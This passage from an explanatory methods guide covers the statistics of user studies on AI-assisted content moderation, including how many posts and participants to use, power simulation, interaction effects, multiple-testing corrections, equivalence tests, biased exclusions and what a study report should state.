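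Participants don't have to judge every post. The last row of the table is an example of *planned missingness*, in which each person sees a random selection of the posts. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* recommends it because detecting small effects may require more than 100 stimuli, and participants get tired if they have to judge all of them.

A large effect can be clear even with few posts. Sekwenz and colleagues used four legal cases and found that arguments for and against had a 28-point advantage. If the advantage varied by 10 points between cases, it would still be well above zero.

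### The case for a few well-chosen posts

Some methodologists think the emphasis on large numbers of stimuli is misplaced. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that five to ten are often more than enough. In this view, researchers should choose stimuli to make sure their proposed cause produces the effect. They should then check whether the effect is consistent by plotting it for each stimulus beside the spread expected from chance alone if the true effect were the same for all.

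One of Simonsohn's examples is an experiment with 20 pairs of stories about revealing another person's secret. On average, people were more willing to reveal an intentional misdeed than an unintentional one, but nearly half the pairs did not show this difference. The largest effect came from a story about self-harm, where participants may have wanted to help the person rather than punish him.

This is good advice for a psychologist who wants to know why explanations work. A platform deciding whether to buy a tool also needs to know the average effect on future posts, and a handful of chosen posts isn't enough to estimate it. The plot is useful in both cases. In BiasX, it would have shown at once that the model's explanations helped on some posts and misled people on others, which can't be seen from the average.

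### Choosing the numbers by simulation

A power analysis estimates how likely a planned study is to detect an effect of a given size. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) used the calculator G\*Power to compute a sample size of 187 participants from an effect size, a desired power of 80%, the degrees of freedom and the number of covariates. These inputs don't include the number of items or how much the items vary.

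A simulation can account for both. Researchers first choose plausible values, preferably from a pilot, for unaided accuracy, the gain from the explanation, and the variation between people, between posts and in the effect. A program then uses these values to generate participants, posts and answers, and runs the planned analysis on them. Power is the share of runs, out of a thousand or so, that detect the gain. The researchers can then vary the number of people and posts and compare the costs. They should also run the simulation with a gain of zero to see how often the analysis finds an effect that isn't there.

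Carton and colleagues set their sample size of 480 participants this way, using variances from a pilot. Their 96 comments were a much better sample than BiasX's ten hard toxic posts. If the effect of highlighting varied by 10 points between comments, the margin of error on their main comparison would grow only from about 3.5 to 4 points.

### Why interactions need far more data

If half the posts in a study are hard, the gain on hard posts and the gain on easy posts are each estimated from half the data. Each estimate then has about twice the variance of the average gain across all posts. Subtracting one from the other adds their variances, so the difference between the gains has about four times the variance of the average gain and twice its standard error.

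The interaction, meaning the difference between an explanation's effects on hard and easy posts, is usually smaller than the average effect. If an explanation adds 7 points on hard posts and 3 on easy ones, the average gain is 5 points and the interaction is 4. Detecting the interaction as reliably as the average takes about (2 × 5 / 4)² ≈ 6 times as much data. If the gains are 6 and 4 points, it takes 25 times as much. The extra data has to come from more posts as well as more participants.

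In the earlier estimate for BiasX, the gain from expert explanations was 8.5 points larger on hard posts than on easy ones, with a margin of error of about 4 points for those 30 posts. If the effect varied by 10 points from post to post within each group, the margin for new posts would be almost 9 points. The effect probably varies less on easy posts, where most people are right anyway, but the difference between hard and easy posts is still much less certain than it first appears.

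Sekwenz and colleagues tested whether the advantage of arguments for and against depended on the kind of AI error, with about 50 people for each combination of error and assistant. The advantage for overly broad errors was 0.40 times that for near misses (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 1.46). It could therefore have been anywhere from about one-ninth as large to somewhat larger.

### Many outcomes and subgroups

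A study might measure accuracy, time, trust, workload and perceived helpfulness, and report each for men, women, liberals and conservatives, which makes 20 tests. If the explanation had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Several corrections deal with this. The table applies them to five invented p-values: 0.004, 0.012, 0.024, 0.045 and 0.30.

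| Correction | Thresholds, from the smallest p-value to the largest | Results that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 for all | 4 |
| Bonferroni | 0.01 for all | 1 |
| Holm | 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025, 0.05, stopping at the first failure | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, accepting everything up to the last pass | 3 |

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections both keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Holm never yields fewer significant results than Bonferroni, so it is the better choice. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, which suits exploratory studies. Carton and colleagues applied it to 25 tests, covering five comparisons on five outcomes. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a study of clinicians, used Holm when comparing good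 advice with poor advice.

Researchers must also decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) treats its eight trust questions as one family, which is sensible because a significant result on any of them could support the claim that trust changed. Naming one main outcome in advance, as Carton and colleagues did with accuracy, reduces the need for correction.

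Readers can check such choices only if the researchers recorded them before they saw the data. *Preregistration* means filing a dated plan that names the outcomes, the statistical model, the sample size and the rules for excluding people. Guo and colleagues preregistered their study. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which results the researchers had predicted in the plan. A preregistered plan can still be flawed. For example, a t-test on ten posts would ignore the variation between them even if it were preregistered.

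### No significant difference is not no difference

The textbook chapter *How big a sample do I need?* warns that small samples can lead researchers to wrongly conclude that an intervention doesn't work. Researchers need an equivalence test to show that two conditions are practically the same.

To test for equivalence, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then test separately whether the difference is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, and both tests must succeed. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

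Sekwenz and colleagues tested whether arguments for and against were equivalent to a single suggestion, within 5 points of accuracy either way, in the cases where the AI was correct. Accuracy was 4.7 points lower with arguments for and against, not a significant difference (p = 0.192). The equivalence test ruled out a gain of 5 points or more (p = 0.011) but not a loss of 5 points or more (p = 0.468). The 90% interval runs from about −11.6 to 2.2 points, so arguments for and against might lower accuracy by more than 10 points when the AI is right. If the two formats were truly equal, the study would have needed about 900 people per condition, rather than 150, for an 80% chance of showing it with this margin.

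By contrast, the Wikipedia experiment was large enough to support a claim that the prediction alone and the prediction with highlighting were nearly equal. Its planned precision implies a 90% interval of about ±3 points, which fits within a 5-point margin but not a 2-point one.

The margin should depend on how much accuracy a platform could tolerate losing. On 10,000 hard posts, a 5-point loss of accuracy means 500 more mistakes. Researchers need to set the margin before they see the results, since almost any two conditions count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough.

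### Excluding people after the experiment has begun

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may no longer be comparable if researchers then remove people for something the condition may have influenced.

Suppose each of two conditions has 150 careful participants, who are right 80% of the time, and 50 careless ones, who are right 50% of the time. Explanations don't affect accuracy, but they make careless participants more likely to report harmless posts. The researchers exclude anyone who reports a harmless post, which removes 40 careless participants from the group with explanations and 10 from the group without.

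| | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of everyone | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| People left after exclusions | 160 | 190 |
| Accuracy of those left | 78.1% | 73.7% |

The exclusions have created a gain of 4.4 points out of nothing.

Sekwenz and colleagues used a rule of this kind, but their description of the participants doesn't break down the exclusions by condition. The paper is also inconsistent: it lists removing people who reported harmless posts as an extra check on several results, although those people should already have been excluded.

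Guo and colleagues planned to exclude participants who gave the same answer throughout more than one block or whose median time was under five seconds. The help participants saw could also affect this behaviour. However, each participant worked under all four conditions, so excluding someone removes them from all four. The result may still apply only to the kind of people who remain.

It is safest to exclude participants using information collected before they see their condition, such as a qualification test or an attention check in the opening questionnaire. For exclusions based on later information, researchers should analyse everyone first and then show whether the exclusions change the result. Carton and colleagues did this with their 22 low scorers and listed how many came from each condition. The only notable change was in the evidence that predictions slow people down, which weakened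 from p = 0.045 to p = 0.067.

### What a report should state

A reader needs the following to judge a study of AI-assisted moderation:

- **Posts:** where they came from, how many there were of each difficulty, who found the hard ones hard, and how many each participant judged.
- **Reference labels:** who decided them, under which policy, and how often those people disagreed.
- **AI help:** exactly what each condition showed, which model and version produced it, and how often its predictions and explanations were correct on these posts.
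- **Participants:** their experience and training, and how many the researchers recruited, assigned and analysed in each condition, with a reason for every exclusion.
- **Sample size:** how the researchers chose the number of people and the number of posts, and what variation they assumed.
- **Statistical model:** the full formula, including which effects vary by participant and which by post.
- **Errors:** false positive and false negative rates for each condition, each as a share of the right kind of post.
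- **Size of the effect:** the gain in percentage points with a confidence interval, and the effect on each post.
- **All the outcomes measured:** including those that showed nothing, with the planned ones marked and any correction for multiple tests.
- **Claims of no difference:** the margin, the reason for it, and when the researchers set it.
- **Data:** every individual decision, with anonymous codes for the participant and the post, so that others can run a different analysis.
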